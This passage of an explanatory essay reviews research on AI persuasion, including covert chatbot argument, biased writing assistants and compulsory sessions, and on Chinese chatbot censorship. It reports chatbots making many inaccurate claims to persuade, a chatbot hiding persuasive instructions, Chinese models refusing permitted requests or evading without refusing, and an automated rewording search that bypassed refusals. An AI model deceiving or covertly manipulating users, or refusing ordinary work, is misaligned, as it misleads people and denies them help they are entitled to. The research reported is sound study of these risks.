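Researchers trained a reward model, a second AI system that scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This is a form of post-training, which is further training that shapes how a finished language model behaves. It raised the persuasive effect of one small, freely available model from about six points to nine, which was at least as good as a version of GPT-4o. Post-training by a model's developer can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

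It is less clear which kind of post-training works best. Hackenburg and colleagues got no clear gain from training models to imitate persuasive conversations. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that training on persuasive arguments helped, but further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. This experiment was much smaller than Hackenburg's, with 835 people, and used written texts instead of conversations.

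An institution would therefore need good data on whose minds had changed, but not the largest model. Employees who pretend to agree would spoil that data, just as they would spoil the results of a loyalty test. A reward model trained on it could get better at making people say they agree without changing what they believe.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues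 estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Most institutions already employ people to persuade, so they would want to know whether AI does it better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did. Of the people who started out opposed, 48% agreed after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person.

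AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It sent replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When limited to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. All these conversations were typed exchanges between strangers, so they give little evidence of how AI compares with a sergeant or teacher whom someone has known for years.

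People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they felt the partner had "lied or made things up". But the topics were national policies, which few people know in detail. Warehouse workers would probably notice if an AI falsely told them their warehouse had no injuries last year. An institution may therefore find it easier to persuade members about distant matters than about conditions they see every day.

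### Does it help to know the person?

Employers and states hold a lot of information about people, so it matters whether AI can use that information to change people's minds. Studies appear to disagree on whether it can. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81.7% higher than when they debated a person.

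That figure combines the effect of personal information with the effect of using AI at all. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were still 21.3% higher than a person's, though chance could explain that difference. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives about 1.5, so the information may have raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 50%. Each of these groups had only 150 debates, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

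*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and generic messages in two experiments with more than 1,800 people each. GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on the place of teachers' politics in the classroom. Every version moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring made no clear difference. The experiments could only detect a gain of two points or more, so they could have missed one as small as the 0.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their far larger study. Argyle and colleagues found conversation no more persuasive than a single generic message, while Hackenburg and colleagues found it more persuasive, perhaps because they used newer models.

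Other results suggest that knowing a little about the audience can make a message more persuasive, but that tailoring it to wrong information can backfire. David Rand and co-authors found that matching political ads to one trait, such as party, could make them 70% more effective than showing everybody the best single ad, according to MIT News. Matching them to several traits added nothing. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments.

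On balance, these experiments suggest that background facts about a person make AI only slightly more persuasive once it is talking with them. One likely reason is that even an AI with no background information can respond to the doubts a person raises. However, none of the experiments gave a model years of someone's emails. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also suggests that the conflicting results may depend on how the models use the personal information they have.

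People's familiarity with an AI may matter more to persuasion than what the AI knows about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it remembered them. But the AI gave advice and did not argue for a position.

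### Agreeing and acting

An institution often cares more about what people do than about what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

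The versions of the AI that did most to change opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate link is still possible, but the results for individual versions also suggest a weak one. The instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. An AI that could combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when to act or asking first for a small commitment, added 23.7.

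This could help an institution that cares more about whether people comply than whether they agree, because it might get people to act without changing their minds. But the AI got most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause, while it changed opinions mostly among people who didn't. In a hospital, such a system might work well on nurses who believe in washing their hands but forget to do it. It would probably work less well on nurses who think the rule is pointless, who are the ones the hospital most needs to align.

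Signing a petition is also easy and usually safe. The experiments don't show that AI could get people to do something difficult or risky, such as reporting a colleague. And when an employer's AI asks a worker to sign something, the request carries a threat that was absent from the experiments. More people might sign, but not only because of the AI's arguments.

Brief influence can be enough for one-time decisions. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When participants got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. That would be a problem for a charity that wants monthly donors. But an army recruiter needs someone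 to stay persuaded only until they sign the contract, and a company might need workers to stay persuaded only until a union vote.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let people choose the topic. They built a chatbot service like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, users trusted the service slightly more. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

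For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about basic income, and everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

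| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, as if in a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in a group. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the full set of questions, and indistinguishable from zero on the question about the monthly payment.

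The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject, even though the researchers had picked one that touches on jobs and money. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of users had still not encountered the subject, and the chatbot had mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations.

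But the rarity of the argument doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received it because of the hidden instructions, the estimated change was only 0.068 SD. Users whose earlier chats offered more openings for the argument received it more than twice as often as other users, but their views didn't change any more. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

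Timing explains part of the tenfold gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was strongest. Among users whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, still less than a third of the open effect. These users weren't a random group, which weakens the comparison.

Some users noticed. Users of the covert chatbot rated it 0.12 SD more biased than users of the ordinary one rated theirs, and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were earning money by using it. People who distrust a commercial chatbot can switch to a competitor. An employer that requires staff to use its own assistant faces less of this pressure, although staff can still stop believing what it tells them.

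Hiding the intention to persuade can make persuasion weaker. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot promoted it under a "Sponsored" label, compared with 40.7% when the chatbot was instructed to hide that it was persuading them. An institution that can compel people to listen might therefore have little reason to hide its intent. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

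Velez and colleagues tested a restrained instruction on a single issue. A determined company could train its model to persuade, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. Either might have a larger effect, but would be easier for outsiders to detect.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant avoids one of the covert chatbot's problems, because the user has already raised the subject by writing about it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

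*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found the same kind of shift in two later experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and that few people realize AI is steering them.

These results matter for workplaces because many jobs involve writing every day with software the employer has chosen. An employer could set the assistant to complete sentences about a reorganization or a union in ways that favour the employer. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had finished writing, so they don't show whether a year of such suggestions would change someone's views or whether people would learn to ignore them.

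### Would repeated sessions add up?

People can stay with an institution for years, so the effect of many conversations matters more to it than the effect of one. Several teams have contacted participants again after a single conversation or task. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) contacted people five weeks after a chatbot had argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, then questioned them again three weeks later.

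| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the original effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

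Conversations about conspiracy theories have had stronger effects. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a tailored chat with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). The drop persisted two months later. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found that such dialogues reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. So AI can weaken beliefs that people hold quite firmly. In these trials, though, the facts usually supported the AI's argument, which they wouldn't do for an institution defending a falsehood.

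To see what repetition might do, suppose each session moves someone by g points, and a share r of the accumulated change survives until the next session. After many sessions, the change levels off at

g / (1 − r)

just after each one. If g is 10 and 40% survives a month, monthly sessions would keep people between about 7 and 17 points from where they started. They would drift back once the sessions stopped. An institution could maintain a modest shift this way, but it would have to keep paying for it, much as hospitals have to keep acting on their hand-washing data.

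The follow-ups don't quite fit a constant monthly loss. If people lost 60% of the change every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about 14% did. A small part of the effect seems to last much longer than the rest. If these lasting parts add up across sessions, years of sessions could change people a great deal, as Barnes's forecast of a companion as influential as a spouse would require. That wouldn't happen if later sessions mainly refreshed the effect of the first. The formula also assumes that the tenth session works as well as the first, but by then people may be bored and have heard all the arguments.

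### When people have to attend

Chen and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Political campaigns put most of their effort into getting voters to receive their messages, because voters avoid them. The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. An institution that can require attendance can ensure that people receive its message.

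An employer that orders workers to attend a session pays for their time. At $30 an hour, a 14-minute session costs $7 in wages. If the sessions won over 13 in every 100 workers, as Chen and colleagues' chatbot did on college fees, the employer would pay about $54 for each worker persuaded, and some of those workers would soon change their minds back. Prisons, armies and schools already control people's time, so their extra cost could be close to nothing.

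Acceptance is harder to predict. The participants in these studies volunteered, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who wouldn't choose such conversations may respond differently. A conscript or prisoner may resent the session, know whose interests it serves, and have been arguing against the institution's position with friends for months. But compulsory sessions would also reach people who avoid politics and may never have formed a firm opinion. Compulsion could therefore make AI persuasion either weaker or stronger than the experiments suggest.

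People who attend don't necessarily pay attention either. An AI tutor can require replies, which a lecturer with 200 recruits cannot, but people can have another chatbot write them. Salvi and colleagues prohibited this and checked every debate for it, even though their participants had volunteered for a single short session. Employees with a compulsory session every week would have more reason to cheat.

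*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came close to the right format by having Italian adults discuss the same assigned topic with the same AI in four weekly sessions. Each session required ten exchanges, and the AI was instructed never to let people change the subject. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, which suggests that the routine was unappealing to people who were free to leave. The project can't show how much the AI persuaded them, because it had no comparison group that talked about something else. The AI was also instructed to point out fallacies, not to win people over to a particular view.

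In the side test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an AI. This moved their opinions by 0.168 SD, five times as much as eight weeks of covert argument about basic income. The result suggests that an assigned discussion can change opinions even when the AI doesn't argue openly, though the test was a single task for volunteers.

Institutions often hold group sessions, where people also see how others react. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants discussed eating habits alongside a simulated fellow participant. People changed their attitudes less when the simulated participant refused to be persuaded than when it was absent. They changed most when it was persuaded after friendly small talk. An institution could fill a session with simulated participants who appear to be persuaded, but a single real sceptic might reduce their influence.

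A proper trial would randomly assign whole work teams or classes to compulsory AI persuasion, compulsory AI sessions on a neutral topic, voluntary persuasion, or nothing. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of annoyance at having to attend. Research ethics committees normally require that people can withdraw, which makes such a trial hard to run on politics or in prisons. An employer could more easily run one on a safety rule, because staff already have to attend safety training.

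The hardest part would be finding out what people really think. Outside researchers could collect answers anonymously and use a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half the people see a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If the average answer is 2.1 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, about 40% of people agree with the extra statement, and nobody has to admit it. The researchers would also need to observe what people did, and follow up a year after the sessions ended.

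If people praised the institution openly while their anonymous answers stayed the same, the sessions would have produced only preference falsification. If anonymous answers changed but reverted within a year, AI could maintain conviction only while the institution controlled people's time. If private opinions kept moving with each session and stayed changed afterwards, there would be much stronger support for the fear that AI could make conformity permanent.

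## Does AI censorship keep people from learning and speaking?

Censorship keeps most people from learning something by making it tedious to find, and AI can also hide that anything is missing. Chatbots built in China often refuse political questions or answer them falsely, and Chinese state media has influenced chatbots built in the United States. People who know what they are looking for can often get around these limits, but an experiment with students in Beijing, several years before ChatGPT, showed that most people don't try.

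### Keywords, reviewers and delays

In the early years of China's internet, reviewers at government agencies and technology companies read posts and deleted those they considered politically problematic, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026). Lists of forbidden keywords caught the most predictable phrases. As the number of users passed a billion, platforms such as WeChat and Weibo added AI tools that scan text, photos and video as people post them.

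Censors can also leave information available but make it slow or awkward to reach. The political scientist Margaret Roberts calls this friction. Most people will read something else if a foreign news site loads slowly or opens only through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country.

Chinese censors also left a lot of criticism online. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts found that the censors concentrated on removing posts that could help people act together. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes sense for a government. Complaints help leaders learn about corrupt officials and failing policies, whereas a call to gather lets people who have been hiding their opinions see that others share them.

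Language models can catch euphemisms that aren't on any keyword list. TechCrunch reported on a dataset of instructions for training a language model to censor. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, told the outlet that such a model would be much more efficient and precise than keyword filters and manual review. The dataset shows that somebody wanted to build this system, but not how well it worked.

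A chatbot can also answer a question with the approved view, where older censorship would have removed the page. Because people use chatbots to draft, translate and plan, a refusal can make it harder for them to speak as well as to learn.

Automatic censorship already reaches private conversations. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi and "immortality". The message stayed visible on the user's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it. A plain keyword filter could have done this, so the case doesn't show that AI was involved.

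### How a chatbot gets approved in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, according to Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The companies have to work out what this means for millions of possible questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then checks their work. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public goes through roughly these steps:

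1. It filters the text it will train the model on. Chinese companies remove problematic material and compile lists of sensitive keywords, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*.
2. It prepares between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.
3. It tests whether the model gives "safe" answers, using a further 20,000 to 70,000 questions.
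4. It completes a security assessment and registers its algorithm with the regulator. This extends an earlier duty to register recommendation algorithms. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.
5. It launches the chatbot, often with a separate filter on the answers. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal.
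6. It keeps adjusting the system. The regulator audits chatbots for their answers to political questions, and during a campaign in 2025 it reported that companies had improved their filters. It can fine companies or shut them down.

Pan and Xu found that some prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and erase the conversation from the user's history. Users who kept trying could also have their accounts suspended.

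The penalties give companies a reason to refuse too much, because a forbidden answer can get them into trouble and an unnecessary refusal usually won't. When Pan and Xu asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the reason was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao. After a false positive like this, a tourist has to look elsewhere for the advice.

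### What the chatbots refuse and get wrong

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They tested some models in 2023 and others in 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models the researchers checked. Some wrong answers disputed the question's premise. For example, a Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. One said that China "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" without mentioning that it blocks foreign sites. Another model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese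 scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That may have been an ordinary error caused by having little about Liu in the training data, but censorship could be why the data contained so little.

The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models aren't just worse or more cautious in general. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also supports this. On material from Wikipedia articles, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. The topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

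Pan and Xu can't prove that the regulations caused the difference. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the rules took effect, but it also came from an academic group that may have had other priorities.

Liu and colleagues isolated the political trigger for refusals by changing only the place names in requests for help with lawful, peaceful activities, such as writing a statement or organizing a petition. In one case, the Chinese chatbot Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

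| Where the activity takes place | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | 0.3% |

The American models were also more reluctant when the request concerned China, though much less so.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organize people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organize in support of the government. This resembles the older pattern of tolerating criticism while suppressing collective action, except that the models also refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone.

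Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the same requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four recognized criticism as non-mobilizing 95% of the time, and the fourth refused to classify some of the requests. The excess refusals therefore seem to come from how companies trained or filtered the models, not from a failure to understand the text.

Liu and colleagues argue that this broad refusal deprives rulers of useful criticism. But a company can record the questions its chatbot refuses, and a private question may reveal more about someone's worries than a public post. A government with access to those records could learn a lot, at least until people realized this and stopped asking.

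Counting refusals can also understate censorship. Among the models' political answers, 23% in Chinese and 2% in English avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by adding heavy qualifications or recommending official channels. A user who gets a polite, lengthy reply may not notice that it lacks what they asked for.

In preliminary results, an automated search that reworded requests got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused. But the search could make up to 64 attempts per request and used a library of known tricks. Few people with a passing question would go to that trouble, so these refusals can deter them even though they can often be bypassed.

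### State media in models built elsewhere

A government can also influence models that it doesn't regulate, because AI companies train models on text from the internet, where state media is free, plentiful and widely copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training dataset for passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%.

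Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from elsewhere on the internet, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave further training to Llama 2, an American model whose original training included little Chinese. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it answered questions about China more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

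Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. The team later repeated some of its tests on newer models, which still gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

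The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Other differences between languages could explain part of this, and the companies don't publish their training data. The experiment with Llama shows that state media can have this effect, but not how much of the bias in commercial models comes from state media.

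This influence can work even if nobody intends it. A reader who would distrust a claim in a state newspaper may accept it from an American chatbot, because the answer doesn't show where the claim came from.

### Do alignment methods help censors?

Ball and Hackemann argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". They accept that the research is necessary, but think the researchers pay too little attention to who might use it. The methods for stopping a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from describing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

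Developers can censor a model at three stages. Filtering the training data is expensive but can leave the model with no knowledge of an event. Post-training is cheaper. Developers can reward the answers they prefer or give the model written principles to follow, and a government can supply those principles. Once the model is in use, developers can add hidden instructions and output filters, which cost almost nothing and can be changed overnight but leave the model's knowledge intact.

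Private companies have the same power. Waight and colleagues note that xAI, the American developer of Grok, acknowledged that a software change had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic.

The main reply is that these methods also make models more accurate. A model without post-training would reproduce whatever its training data contained, including state propaganda, so it would not be neutral. Waight and colleagues suggest that companies could use extensive further training to remove the difference between a model's Chinese and English answers. They caution that this might hide the propaganda's influence without removing it, and cite research suggesting that it is hard to undo the effect of particular training data without damaging a model. Still, correcting the bias requires many of the same tools a censor would use.

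So the methods don't determine which way a model will lean. It matters more whether better methods would help censors do something they can't already do. Governments can ban foreign models and filter keywords without help from alignment research, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. But the experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that this research could help them a lot by making censored models harder to trick into answering. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were much harder to trick than the Chinese models, although they weren't the strictest. If Chinese companies learned to make their refusals equally robust, people would lose a way around the censorship.

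Ball and Hackemann would allow the research to continue, but they propose outside audits, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that no single developer decides what everyone can read. Competition helps only people who can access the other models and have a reason to use them.

### Free access was not enough

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the economists Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether people read uncensored news once they can. From 2015 to 2017, they ran an experiment with university students in Beijing (about 1,400, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*). One group kept the ordinary, censored internet. A second got a free tool to bypass the censorship. A third got the tool and four months of encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes that paid $2.50 each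 and required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

The students who got only the tool spent almost no time on foreign news sites during the 18 months. Encouragement raised the share who activated the tool by 14 percentage points, and the encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped. They went on to spend 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students with access alone, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

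The extra reading was modest but increased when there was sensitive news. Around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, encouraged students spent an average of nine minutes on the New York Times, while students who only had access spent about two, according to the American Economic Association. Encouraged students also knew more about current events and became more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government.

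Demand for uncensored information was therefore low at first, but it could grow. The students may have had little idea what they were missing, or little reason to expect foreign news to be better. After reading it for a while, many wanted more. A government that relies on making uncensored news inconvenient to reach is safe only as long as most people never get into the habit of reading it. But the habit spread slowly, because students told others little of what they learned.

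These were students at Chinese universities who had volunteered for a study, so a factory worker or pensioner might respond differently. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with chatbots. Researchers could give people a free, uncensored assistant and see whether they ever asked it about politics. If they behaved like the Beijing students, most wouldn't ask much.

This makes it matter less to a censor that people can trick a chatbot into answering. Pan and Xu expect politically informed users to ask sensitive questions mainly to test the system, and to learn little from the result. People who ask because they don't know the answer lose more from censorship, and they are also the least likely to recognize a false answer.

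### When censorship is sudden

Censorship can lead people to seek out the information it is meant to keep from them. In their 2018 paper, *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, millions of people got VPNs in response. Most wanted their photos back, but the VPNs also let them reach other blocked sites, and many joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier. Although they had shown little interest in politics before, they began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists.

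Unlike the Beijing students with free access, Instagram's users were already in the habit of using the service that was blocked. They also knew at once that the government had taken something from them. Censors who want to avoid this reaction have reason to block a service before people depend on it. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, about three months after its launch, when few people anywhere relied on it for their work.

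A chatbot that has always given the approved answer takes nothing away from its users, so they have no similar reason to look for a way around it. This is probably the biggest advantage for a censor of using AI rather than blocking websites. The censorship could still fail if the falsehood were obvious, or if the government suddenly restricted an assistant that people used every day. For example, if a chatbot suddenly stopped discussing a local factory explosion, its users might look for a foreign chatbot.

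### Does censorship weaken the censor's own AI?

Repression also affects the data that censors use to train their software. The political scientist Eddie Yang (not Chen's co-author) studied this using 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese company's model that scores how politically sensitive a post is. According to Yang, censorship software became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people may start saying things they had been afraid to say.

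More posts of the same kind hardly helped because, as Crooked Timber explains, they all came from people who were censoring themselves. Uncensored Chinese posts from Twitter helped much more. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and Roberts describe this as a two-way flow, in which censored text shapes AI built in democracies while text from democracies improves AI used for repression.

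Newer models probably overcome part of this weakness. They learn from text written all over the world, including uncensored Chinese text, so they don't depend only on what people dare to post on Weibo. In the classification test by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models could recognize political criticism and calls to organize. Censors can also describe a new forbidden topic to a language model in a sentence, whereas an older classifier might have needed thousands of labelled examples.

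But Liu and colleagues wrote their test requests in clear language. People under censorship often write less clearly, and their slang differs from what Chinese speakers use on foreign platforms. Law notes that foreign workers hired to label such posts also struggle with this slang. The White Paper protesters of 2022 held up blank sheets, which had no text for software to read. A current model could probably recognize the gesture once somebody had told it what the paper meant, but by then the protest would already have begun to spread.

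Human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases, and Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost of keeping order. Nobody seems to have repeated Yang's experiment with a current language model during a real crisis. Doing so would be the best test of whether the weakness remains.

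## What schools, radio and coercive thought reform did to belief

Some people still held beliefs that school had taught them half a century earlier, but the effect of schooling is smaller than commonly believed. Radio propaganda has led people to act, mainly where they already agreed with it. Captors who controlled almost everything about adult prisoners' lives got many of them to confess or collaborate, but converted very few. The longest follow-up of AI persuasion lasted about ten months, so the best evidence of what years of effort can do comes from these older methods.

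### Schools built to teach obedience

Many governments created mass schooling in the hope that it would make people obey. *Education or Indoctrination?* (Paglayan, 2022) uses data from 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015 to examine how primary school enrolment changed after civil wars. Twelve of the wars took place under undemocratic governments. In those countries, about 20% of children were enrolled just before the war. Within 20 years after the war, enrolment was 11 percentage points higher than the trend in countries without a war would predict.

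Rulers spoke openly about what they wanted from schools. Frederick II of Prussia, whose school system other countries copied, wanted village children to learn enough religion and morals not to steal or murder, but not to learn so much that they would leave for the cities to become clerks. Johann Felbiger, who wrote some of Prussia's school reforms, thought teachers should convince pupils instead of forcing them, so that they would "learn to obey even in situations where force is absent".

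After a civil war in 1859, Chile's president told Congress that ignorance had caused much of the disorder, and that the most urgent task was to provide schools to correct the masses' "bad habits". The government then expanded schooling much more in Atacama, a rebel province, than in neighbouring Coquimbo, where it had defeated the rebels easily.

Paglayan stresses that this is evidence of what rulers wanted, not of what schools achieved. France passed a major school law in 1833 after several years of unrest, and enrolment rose from 32% in 1832 to 71% by 1848, when a revolution overthrew the monarchy that had passed the law. The revolution doesn't prove that the lessons failed, because the first pupils were barely adults by then and most of the population had never attended the new schools.

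Not every country built schools for this reason, either. *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, Education Next's review of Paglayan's later book, points out that almost all white men in the United States could vote before mass public schooling began. The American Civil War also didn't lead to the kind of state school-building that followed conflicts elsewhere.

### New textbooks in China

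To measure whether lessons change beliefs, researchers need groups of pupils who are alike except for what they were taught. China created such groups between 2004 and 2010, when its provinces switched to new politics textbooks in different years. In each province, students who started high school just before the switch studied different books from those who started a year later. In *Curriculum and ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students in 2013. They checked whether attitudes changed sharply between year groups when a province switched, and whether the same year groups differed in provinces that hadn't just switched.

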